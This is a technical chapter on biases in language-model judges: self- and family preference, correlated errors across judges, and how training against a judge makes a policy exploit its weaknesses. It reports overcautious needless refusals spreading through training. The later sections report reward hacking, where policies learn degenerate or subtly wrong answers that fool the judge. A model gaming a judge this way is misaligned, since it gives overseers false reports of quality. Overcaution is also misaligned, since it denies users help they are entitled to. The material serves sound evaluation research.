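A judge may rate answers from its own developer's models more highly than people do. Studies of this family preference often separate it from self-preference, a judge's preference for answers it wrote itself. To look for either, the analyst has judges from several families score the same answers, then builds a table with a row for each judge and a column for each family that wrote answers. Each cell compares the judge's pass rate (or win rate, for pairs) with the human rate for the same answers, and the same human labels are used for every row.

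In this hypothetical example, two judges pass or fail the same answers from families A and B.

| | Answers from A | Answers from B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from A | 84% (human 70%), gap +14 | 66% (human 60%), gap +6 |
| Judge from B | 66% (human 70%), gap −4 | 62% (human 60%), gap +2 |

The judge from A passes its own family's answers 18 points more often than B's, but people also rate A's answers higher, by 10 points. It passes A's answers 18 points more often than the judge from B does, but it is also the more lenient judge. The gaps from the human rates separate these effects:

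leniency = average of the judge's gaps

family preference = gap on its own family − gap on the other family

The judge from A has a leniency of 10 points and a family preference of 8. The judge from B is slightly strict (−1 point) and has a family preference of 6. Without the human rates, the analyst could calculate only the sum of the two preferences, (84 − 66) − (66 − 62) = 14 points, and not how much belongs to each judge.

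Estimating family preference requires many labels because it involves subtracting one uncertain gap from another. If the judge from A disagrees with people on 20% of answers, 300 labelled answers from each family give a margin of error of about 7 points, so a preference of 8 points is barely distinguishable from zero.

Random errors pull a judge's pass rate towards one half, which can also look like a preference. Suppose people pass 90% of one family's answers and 60% of another's. A judge that gets a random 10% of verdicts wrong will pass 82% and 58%. Its pass rates are 8 and 2 points below the human ones, so it seems to favour the weaker family by 6 points. As with length, the analyst should check the judge's two error rates separately for each family.

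### Win rates and the strength of a family

In pairwise comparison, a judge can't be lenient to every family, because only one answer in each pair can win. But a judge from a strong family will usually give that family many wins simply because its answers are good. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading such win counts can be. For each of 194 prompts, judges from four families compared answers from every pair of those families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge saw its own answers. The last two columns of the table measure favour in two ways.

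| Family | Win rate, own judge | Win rate, other three judges | Own judge minus other judges | Own family minus other families, same judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62% | 54% | +8 points | +16 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54% | 51% | +3 | +6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54% | 46% | +8 | +6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 50% | 42% | +8 | 0 |

The last column mostly reflects how good each family's answers are (it correlates 0.95 with the family's strength), which is why Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi neutral. Comparing different judges on the same family's answers removes that effect, and all four judges then favour their own family, by 6.7 points on average. This comparison slightly overstates the preference because the other judges favour rival families. Measured against the average of all four judges, the preferences are a quarter smaller.

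The main comparison has no human reference, so Awuni and colleagues had two people rate a subset. The raters agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and controlling for their verdict in a regression did not reduce the effect. These labels were noisy (kappa 0.48), so they can't rule out small differences in quality. The judges are also old models, and their verdicts changed with the order of the answers in 55% of pairs. Each of these pairs counts as half a win for each side, which hides any real preference.

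Familiar wording may be part of the cause. The judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to their own family's text as to other text, and adding this measure to the regression cut the same-family coefficient by 61%. The researchers treat this as an association, because text can be both easier to predict and better.

Not every judge favours its own family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared judges in the same way on feedback about stories. A Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.8 points and a Llama judge by 2.6, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were.

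### The 2023 figures

The best-known early figures come from the MT-Bench study, in which Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that model judges and people gave to six models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that the data were too limited and the differences too small to tell whether self-preference was the cause. A controlled experiment was difficult because they couldn't easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

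Human error could also produce a figure like GPT-4's. If a model deserves to win 90% of its pairs, raters with the same 10% error rate would give it only 82%, so a perfect judge would seem to favour it by 8 points. GPT-4 was the strongest of the six models, so this could explain much of its apparent preference for itself. Claude-v1's 25% is harder to explain this way.

### The regression in *Play Favorites*

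Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, extended the comparison with people to a regression that covers many judges at once:

judge's score = a + b × human score + γ × own + λ × family + c

Here a is the judge's general leniency, b is how closely its scores follow human ones, and c is a constant for each criterion. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "Family" is 1 if another model from the same developer wrote it. Both are otherwise 0. γ is self-preference and λ is family preference, both measured by comparing answers that people scored the same.

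Nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral answered 596 prompts (open questions and texts to summarise) and then judged all 5,364 answers. Three trained raters scored every answer on six criteria, such as helpfulness and faithfulness to the source text, and the average of their scores was the reference.

| Judges | Self-preference (γ) | Family preference (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Positive | Positive |
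| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Positive | Positive |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude v2 | Close to zero | Positive |
| Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, Mistral 7B | Small | None found |
| Llama 3 8B | Negative | None found |

The self-preference effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1. But the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so self-preference could change which ranks higher. Most judges showed more self-preference on open questions than on summaries. Llama 3 8B's negative figure came largely from faithfulness, where it marked its own answers down although people saw little difference between models.

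Answer length did not explain the results. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues added it to the regression, γ and λ hardly changed. The judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this link almost disappeared once the regression included the human scores.

Noise in the human scores is a more serious concern. When a predictor is noisy, a regression underestimates its effect, and some of the real difference in quality ends up in γ and λ. The raters' average Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28, though all three gave the same score 81% of the time. This error would make strong models appear to favour their own answers and weak models appear to underrate theirs, which fits the results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model that also favoured its own answers. The estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also stayed significant when the researchers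 removed the two weakest models' answers.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

The main objection to claims of self-preference is that a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where an answer key or a test program can verify each answer. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On pairs with exactly one correct answer, the objection largely held for strong judges. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time.

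The result is very different for pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. On these pairs, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they tended to choose their own answer more often.

A judge that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* For questions the judge had answered wrongly, they had it compare the correct answer with its own wrong answer, and the same correct answer with another model's wrong answer. They measured self-preference as how much more the judge favoured its own wrong answer than the other model's.

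On 50 factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answer a 62% probability of being better. Other models' wrong answers got about 43%, which leaves 19 points of self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues found that this control removed an average of 90% of the measured effect, and about half of the results were no longer significant. GPT-4 favoured other models' weaker news summaries over its own weaker ones by 18 to 23 points. Self-preference therefore seems to be real for some judges, but much smaller than it appears without the control. When this method is used to test for family preference, the control answers should come from other developers' models, because the judge might also favour answers from its own family.

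Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used verified criteria with newer judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each judge, they calculated how often it wrongly passed a criterion that its own answer had failed, and divided this by the same judge's rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient to both.

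On simple instructions, such as using no commas, the ratio was above 1 for 11 of 12 judges, but significantly above 1 for only two. On code, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 judged 97% of the code tests correctly, so its ratio probably compares a small error rate with a tiny one. A strong model's mistakes are also harder to spot, but GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in each of three groups of tasks that were about equally hard to judge.

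The same study suggests that self-preference doesn't always extend to other models in the judge's family. On medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points out of 100 more than expected from its general leniency, but gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B 1.5 points less than expected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself 1.5 points more than expected and gave GPT-5 1.9 points more. The reference was a majority vote of five judges from different families, so these figures measure how far a judge departs from other judges, not from people.

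### Other judges as the reference

Using unrelated judges as the reference is much cheaper than using people. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the win rate a model gave its own answers and subtracted the win rate three unrelated judges gave them. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a 52.3% win rate against Llama-3.1-70B's. The three unrelated judges gave them 54.5%, so by that standard Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Comparing Qwen's figure only with Llama's, which was 50.0%, would have suggested mild favouritism.

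The researchers also compared the three judges with people on 100 pairs. The win rates were close (66% and 63%), but the verdicts on individual pairs matched only 74% of the time. This agreement is enough to detect a large bias in a win rate, but not to determine which answer in a given pair is better.

A judge unrelated to the models it grades can still be a weak judge. In this study, the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B showed a self-preference of 42 points. A judge that guessed would pick its own answers half the time, so if those answers deserved to win 8% of the time, it would show the same gap without favouring itself. With the control used by Roytburg and colleagues, the same model's self-preference on similar questions fell from 50% to about zero, which supports this explanation.

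### Judges that favour models trained on their outputs

A judge can also favour another developer's model if that model learned from the judge's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against each other.

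The score for a pair of judges measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average for that student, as a percentage of that average. For example, if one judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 20%. The score is the mean of the two judges' excesses. Because both judges rate the same students, a difference in the students' quality can't produce a high score.

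| Judges, each with its own student | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both pairs with high scores include Gemini, while GPT-4o and Llama hardly favoured their own students over each other's. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences that differ from Gemini's. As in the two-by-two example, the score can't show which judge in a pair is responsible without human labels, and the main experiment had none.

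The effect grew with the share of training data that came from the related model. Slicing by developer alone would miss it, because here the judge and the student come from different companies. The source label should therefore also record which models generated an answering model's training data, though developers often keep this secret.

### Why agreement across families is weak evidence

When judges from different developers agree on a verdict, one judge's preference for its own model family is less likely to explain it. But the verdict may still be wrong, because judges from different families, like the two in the riddle study, share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had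 picked among the wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even across developers. Grading other models against one model's answers overrated weaker models that shared its mistakes, especially those from the same developer. Family preference can therefore come from shared errors as well as from favoring a familiar style.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much correlated errors weaken a panel of nine judges from seven model families. The judges labeled sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset, each of which also had labels from 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. The design-effect formula for pairs that share a prompt also applies to judges, and it makes the nine equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they matched the human majority only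 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have matched it when they agreed.

Newer judges also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 answer pairs with reference labels. The judges averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Although these frontier models come from different companies, their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

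Some of this overlap could come from wrong reference labels, because accurate judges are all marked wrong when the label is wrong. If 4% of labels were wrong and each judge independently misjudged 4% of pairs, measured accuracy would be about 92% and the correlation 0.46. Wrong labels are a less likely explanation for a second dataset, about safety, where accuracy was only 71% and the correlation was 0.60. The judges may be applying a shared standard there that differs from the raters'. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that judges from different vendors agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The possible reasons it lists include literal reading of the criteria and shared training data.

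Comparing judges with each other can reveal a tendency specific to one model family, but not one that all the judges share, such as the low credit all six gave for length in the Bridge study. To detect a shared tendency, the analyst needs human labels on some of the pairs where every judge agrees. These are the pairs a team short of money is most likely to leave unlabelled.

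## Predicting where training against the judge would push a model

A judge with a clear bias can still rank models well. *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that listen to two spoken answers and pick the better one. When people had rated a pair as a tie and one answer was at least five tokens (words or parts of words) longer, every judge tended to prefer the longer answer. Yet one of these judges, GPT-4o-Audio, produced a ranking of whole systems that had a correlation above 0.9 with the human ranking. Manakul and colleagues explain that the bias mainly affects pairs that are close in quality, and ties made up only about 20% of their data. The bias also didn't favour any particular system.

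Neither condition holds in training. The algorithm compares answers from the same policy, so they are usually close in quality. The policy can also change how long its answers are, so a length bias favours whichever version writes more.

### How an overpaid feature grows

The standard training objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. A small β means strong optimization pressure. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, give the policy that maximises this objective. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the result, so the quantity

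reward − β × log(new probability / old probability)

must be the same for every answer to a prompt. Solving for the new probability gives

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose people value refusals and other answers equally, but the judge scores refusals 0.2 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula then multiplies the odds of a refusal by exp(0.2/β). A refusal rate of 3% corresponds to odds of 0.03/0.97, or 0.031. At β = 0.2, the odds rise to 0.031 × 2.72 = 0.084, which is a refusal rate of about 8%.

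| β | Odds multiplied by | Refusal rate, starting from 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 19% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 63% |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | 99.9% |

The judge's error is the same in every row, but a developer who halves β to get a larger effect from training also squares the factor by which that error multiplies the odds.

An average error can hide larger errors on some prompts. If the judge scores refusals 0.4 too high on half of the prompts and correctly on the other half, the average error is 0.2. At β = 0.05, the refusal rate would reach 99% on the first half and stay at 3% on the second, so the analyst needs to slice the prompts as well as the answers.

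A feature can become rarer under training even when its signed gap is positive. Suppose people would score refusals 0.3 lower than other answers, and the judge scores them only 0.1 lower. The signed gap is +0.2, but the judge still prefers the other answers. At β = 0.05, training against this judge would cut the refusal rate from 3% to 0.4%, while training on people's own scores would cut it below 0.01%. GPT-4o in Pasch's study fit this pattern on average, since it chose ethical refusals more often than users did but usually preferred the other answer. Training against such a judge would leave more refusals than training on people's scores, and could increase refusals on the particular prompts where the judge does prefer them.

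The formula describes the end of training but not the path. For the path, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In each training step, the average level of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the step multiplies each answer's probability. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, this covariance equals

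p(1 − p) × (average factor with the trait − average factor without it)

where p is the share of answers that have the trait. The term p(1 − p) is 0.03 when p is 3% and 0.25 when p is 50%, so the same advantage moves the rate almost nine times as fast at 50%. A feature can creep up for a long time and then spread quickly.

The equation also covers features that the judge doesn't reward in themselves. The judge in the earlier example favoured bold text and was neutral about length, but the longer answer usually had more bold text. Training against that judge would therefore lengthen answers as well, at least at first. The analyst needs the plain gap for each feature to forecast what will grow, and the regression that separates length from bold text to find which of them causes the growth.

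### What happens to headline agreement

In the opening example, the judge agreed with people on 30% of pairs with exactly one refusal and 84% of the rest. Such pairs made up 5% of the test set, and headline agreement was 81%. If training raises their share to 50%, agreement becomes

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 84% = 57%

although the judge itself hasn't changed. A developer who keeps testing the judge on the original answers will go on measuring 81%.

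Overall agreement can mislead even when it is measured on fresh answers. If a policy refuses at rate p and its answers are independent, the share of pairs with exactly one refusal is 2p(1 − p). This share is about 6% when p is 3%, peaks at 50% when p is 50%, and then falls as more pairs contain two refusals. At a refusal rate of 90%, it is only 18%. If the judge still agrees with people on 84% of the other pairs, overall agreement recovers to 74%, even though the policy now refuses most questions. The analyst should therefore track the refusal rate alongside agreement.

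### Exposure and the first weakness to be exploited

Training can reward only the answers a policy produces, so the judge's score for a kind of answer has no effect if the policy never writes it. Exposure is how often the policy produces a kind of answer, multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which weakness a policy will exploit. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. The only reward came from a judge that compared each answer with the correct one. They studied 14 patterns of degenerate answer, which contain no solution but which some judges accept.

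The original policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too few for training to reinforce. To make them more common, the researchers first fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by degenerate ones. They trained three versions, rotating the shares so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. They then measured how often the policy produced each pattern, using 4,000 answers at each difficulty level, and how often each judge accepted it, using 471 problems.

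The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test answers that followed it and were wrong but accepted by the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2.

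The 12 runs share three starting policies, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent runs. Six further runs, each from its own starting policy, make the result more convincing. In these, the researchers seeded only two patterns and chose them so that exposure disagreed with one of the simpler measures. The table shows two of the six runs, both with the same judge. It lists exposure as the expected number of wrongly accepted answers among the 256 the policy writes in each step.

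| Run | Pattern | Policy's rate | False-acceptance rate | Exposure per step | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| 1 | B | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| 2 | B | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| 2 | C | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

The model came to exploit a different pattern in the first run and pattern B in the second, although the judge was equally lenient towards pattern B in both. An audit of the judge alone could not have predicted this. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit in all six runs. It also predicted the timing fairly well, since doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation.

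The judges' overall accuracy didn't show which of them would be exploited. On the policy's ordinary answers, six of the seven judges had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right and on wrong answers) of 93% to 99%; the researchers didn't measure the seventh. One judge scored 97.9% and was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from scored 93.3% and was exploited in one. The more accurate judge was more lenient towards some of the degenerate answers, which are rare in a normal test set.

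### Why easy prompts were safe

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and none on easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. The algorithm calculates an answer's advantage by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward of the eight answers to that problem, and dividing by the standard deviation of those eight rewards. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer gets an advantage of 2.5. If it accepts five, each gets only 0.7.

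The judge's acceptance of ordinary answers also matters. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. A pattern that the judge accepts half the time is therefore better than average on hard problems, where training increases it, and worse than average on easy ones, where training reduces it. A refined score builds this in:

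p × (f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Here p is the policy's rate of producing the pattern, f is the judge's false-acceptance rate for it, and q is the share of all the policy's answers that the judge accepts. The score is positive only if f exceeds q. It predicted the same first exploits as plain exposure in the main runs. It separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones better than plain exposure did, mostly because patterns on easy problems scored low. The mix of sources also differed between hard and easy problems, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

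In four more runs, a fixed rule rejected one pattern outright. Exposure predicted three of the four outcomes. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems, but it also accepted 26% of all answers, so the pattern had almost no advantage.

This result suggests looking for weak slices among prompts where ordinary answers rarely satisfy the judge, because a single wrongly accepted answer there has a large effect on the policy. The analyst should measure exposure separately on prompts that the current policy handles badly, because an average over all prompts will understate the danger there.

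### Errors that spread to new questions

The formula treats every prompt separately, but a real policy generalises from its training prompts to others. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied which of a judge's errors spread in this way. In 814 training runs, they trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only if the judge would accept the answer more than half the time.

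At their normal settings, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the models learned to answer nearly everything. The researchers therefore made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained model's answers. The judge Qwen3.5-9B then rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, although it gave that answer a 96% probability of being correct.

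The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 correctly before training, but this judge rejected 11 of those answers. The researchers then tested the trained model on new questions about 187 former-state capitals that it had known before training. It refused to answer 98% of them, including those about the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia, but refused only 1% of questions about present-day capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of the former states it had refused to answer about, so it still knew most of them.

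Overall accuracy and abstention looked normal for a judge this strict, even though the model had lost nearly the whole slice. Any judge this strict makes a model abstain often, so the fair comparison is with models that abstain equally often but whose grader rejected right answers at random. Averaged over the strict judges, the models declined to answer 25.5 questions they knew per 100 new questions, against 26.6 for the comparison models.

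To check that the verdicts on those 12 answers were the cause, the researchers replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts copied from another strict judge, Mistral-Nemo. They edited only the verdicts on the 12 answers and trained two models for each version of the list.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Former-state capitals Llama refuses | Former-state capitals Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
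| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Rejecting four right answers among 750 questions was enough to make Llama stop answering most questions in the slice. The scoring may explain this sudden change. If Llama's five wrong answers score nothing and the grader accepts all 12 right ones, answering the 17 former-state questions scores 0.71 on average, compared with 0.5 for "I don't know". If the grader rejects four of the right answers, the average falls to 0.47, just below 0.5.

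The judge doesn't have to be extremely strict. In another test, the fixed verdicts came from a judge that accepted as many answers as an answer key would. Rejecting the 12 answers instead of accepting them raised Llama's refusal rate on the new former-state questions from 5% to 90%, while the model abstained on only 6% to 8% of questions overall.

A trained model can also differ more between slices than its judge does. Of the capitals that Llama knew, OLMo-2, a strict judge, would reject 84% for former states and 46% for present-day ones. The model trained against it refused 89% for former states and only 5% for present-day ones. An analyst therefore can't assume that if a judge has 60% agreement with human raters on a slice, the trained model will keep 60% of its ability there.

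Combining judges didn't help when strictness stayed the same. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and models trained against that vote refused to give 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known before training. The five judges come from different developers but tend to reject the same answers, like the panels with correlated errors in the section on model family.

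### What spreads and what doesn't

Most of a judge's errors on single answers do not carry over to other questions. Yue and Vance measured this by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on the training questions.

| Grader's error | Effect on new questions, as a share of the effect in training |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers picked by an arbitrary code | 0.01 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
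| Rejects the right answers that a strict judge doubts | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects right answers on whole types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

An error spreads if the policy can detect when it applies, either from the question or from the form of its own answer. Length is detectable in this way on any question. In the test of long answers, the grader accepted 80% of wrong answers with at least five words, and longer answers spread to new questions in all 8 runs. Concern about length predates language-model judges. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues studied how length relates to reward in training from human feedback, and Yue and Vance cite that work as evidence that reward models favour surface features.

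A breakdown by slice can predict the results of training mainly because the features that define a slice, such as topic, length or refusal, are often ones a policy can also recognise.

The evidence comes from short factual questions, and all but a few of the runs included a penalty that kept the models close to their starting point. The effect was weaker in three smaller models. The researchers also tried to prepare a test with 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful open-ended requests, which the model could refuse. The judges' rejections of harmless answers didn't concentrate on any category, so there was no blind spot to pass on, and they trained no models. Whether ethical refusals spread in the same way is still unknown.

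### Does a better judge help?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) described over-optimization, in which true quality first rises and then falls as training against a learned reward model continues. According to Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), they also found less over-optimization with larger reward models. Wang asked a similar question about language-model judges that see a mathematics solution but not the correct answer, training two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges with 0.6 to 8 billion.

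Wang measured each judge's ability by its AUC, the chance that it scores a right answer above a wrong one (0.5 is guessing). The table shows five of the seven judges used with the smaller policy, which solved 33% of test problems before training. At the start, each judge's acceptance threshold let through 80% of right answers.

| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
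|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

All five judges accepted many more wrong answers after training, while the policy's accuracy stayed the same or fell. Judges with higher AUC tended to be fooled less, with a correlation of −0.69 (95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14) over 12 combinations of judge and policy. Larger judges did better within a model family but not across families, as the last three rows show.

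The evidence is less clear on how soon a policy fools the judge. One theory is that the gap in ability between the two determines this. Wang chose two pairs of runs in advance to test the theory. In one pair, the policy fooled the judge 3.5 times sooner in the run with the larger gap, which contradicts the theory. But 12 combinations were too few to show whether the judge's ability alone explains the speed any better than the gap does.

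A control experiment rewarded the policies for correct answers instead of the judge's approval. The larger policy then improved by 5.4 percentage points, so the judge's rewards caused its earlier failure to improve. The smaller policy didn't clearly improve even when rewarded for correct answers, so its failure to gain accuracy under a judge is only weak evidence of a problem with the judges. Its falls to 9% or 21% are stronger evidence, because its accuracy stayed at 32% in the control experiment.

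Overall ability helped to predict the damage here but not in the loophole study, probably because the policies learned to do different things. Wang found fluent, ordinary-looking solutions with a mistake, such as one that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The policy already wrote many answers like this before training, so a test on its normal answers could measure how well a judge detected them. The degenerate answers in the loophole study were too rare for such a test to cover. A good overall figure is therefore reassuring only for the kinds of answer in the test set. Wang also limits the result to judges not specifically trained to judge, because other researchers found that fine-tuned verifiers can be more accurate and still easy to exploit.

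### Ranking the slices

The studies above suggest a practical procedure for deciding which weak slices matter most in training:

1. Sample several answers from the current policy to each of a few hundred training prompts. Label their features and record the rate of each one.
2. For each feature, collect pairs of answers to the same prompt in which only one answer has it. Get verdicts from the judge and from people, and calculate the signed gap.
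3. Set aside features that the judge chooses less than half the time. They should become rarer in training, even if the judge overrates them.
4. Multiply the signed gap by the policy's rate. This plays the same role as exposure when the judge compares answers instead of accepting or rejecting them.
5. Ask the policy to add the feature to its answers, for example by writing at greater length, and record how often the judge then prefers the new version. This shows how easily the policy could gain by producing more of it.
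6. Rank the features by the result of step 4, and use step 5 to estimate how far each could spread.

In the hypothetical example below, the gaps are in percentage points and the last column is the result of step 5.

| Feature | Judge prefers it | People prefer it | Signed gap | Policy's rate | Gap × rate | Judge prefers the version with it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very long answer | 81% | 61% | 20 | 20% | 4.0 | 70% |
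| Needless refusal | 60% | 15% | 45 | 3% | 1.4 | 60% |
| Invented source | 70% | 20% | 50 | 1% | 0.5 | 30% |
| Degenerate answer | 90% | 0% | 90 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 90% |
| Long disclaimer | 40% | 20% | 20 | 10% | (2.0) | 25% |

The analyst sets disclaimers aside because the judge usually prefers answers without them, then ranks very long answers first, refusals second and invented sources third. Ranking all four features by signed gap alone would put disclaimers first, followed by invented sources, refusals and very long answers. Invented sources have a larger gap than refusals, but they can raise the policy's reward on fewer prompts, perhaps because many questions don't call for a source.

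Step 1 needs a large sample if rare features matter. A feature that is absent from 4,000 answers could still have a true rate of up to 0.075%. That limit was low enough to rule out a first exploit in the loophole study, but a rare feature would be more likely to appear in a longer run or one with more answers per step.

Topics, languages and task types need different treatment because the policy doesn't choose its prompts. It can change how it answers questions about former states, for example, but not how many it gets. The analyst therefore looks for correct answers that the judge rejects and asks what the policy could do instead to score higher. Yue and Vance recommend taking the answers that the untrained model gives most consistently, or a sample that someone has checked, and counting the judge's rejections by kind of question.

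In their data, this count moderately predicted Llama's later refusals with strict judges (a rank correlation of 0.65 over ten kinds of question) and barely predicted them with a more lenient setting (0.14). It also failed when a kind of question was too broad. Judges rejected only 18% of Llama's confident answers about capitals, the lowest figure of the ten, because most of the questions concerned familiar countries. Yet in a fresh set of questions, many about former states and little-known places, Llama later refused 87% of the capital questions it could answer confidently.

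The procedure predicts the first exploit better than later ones. In the six runs with two seeded patterns, the second pattern overtook the first in three. Its exposure before training was only 0.9 to 1.5 accepted answers per step, below the lowest value for any pattern exploited in the main runs. Once the first pattern fills most of each group of answers, it no longer does better than the group's average. Another pattern can then spread if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still produces it occasionally. The degenerate answers in the table could take over in the same way, despite their low rank. The analyst therefore has to repeat the ranking during training, using answers from the current policy.

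The experiments were also limited to policies with at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the loophole study had to seed its patterns artificially. Apart from degenerate answers, the features in the table need no seeding, because ordinary policies already write long answers and sometimes refuse. But nobody has shown that the same ranking works for a frontier model on an open-ended task.

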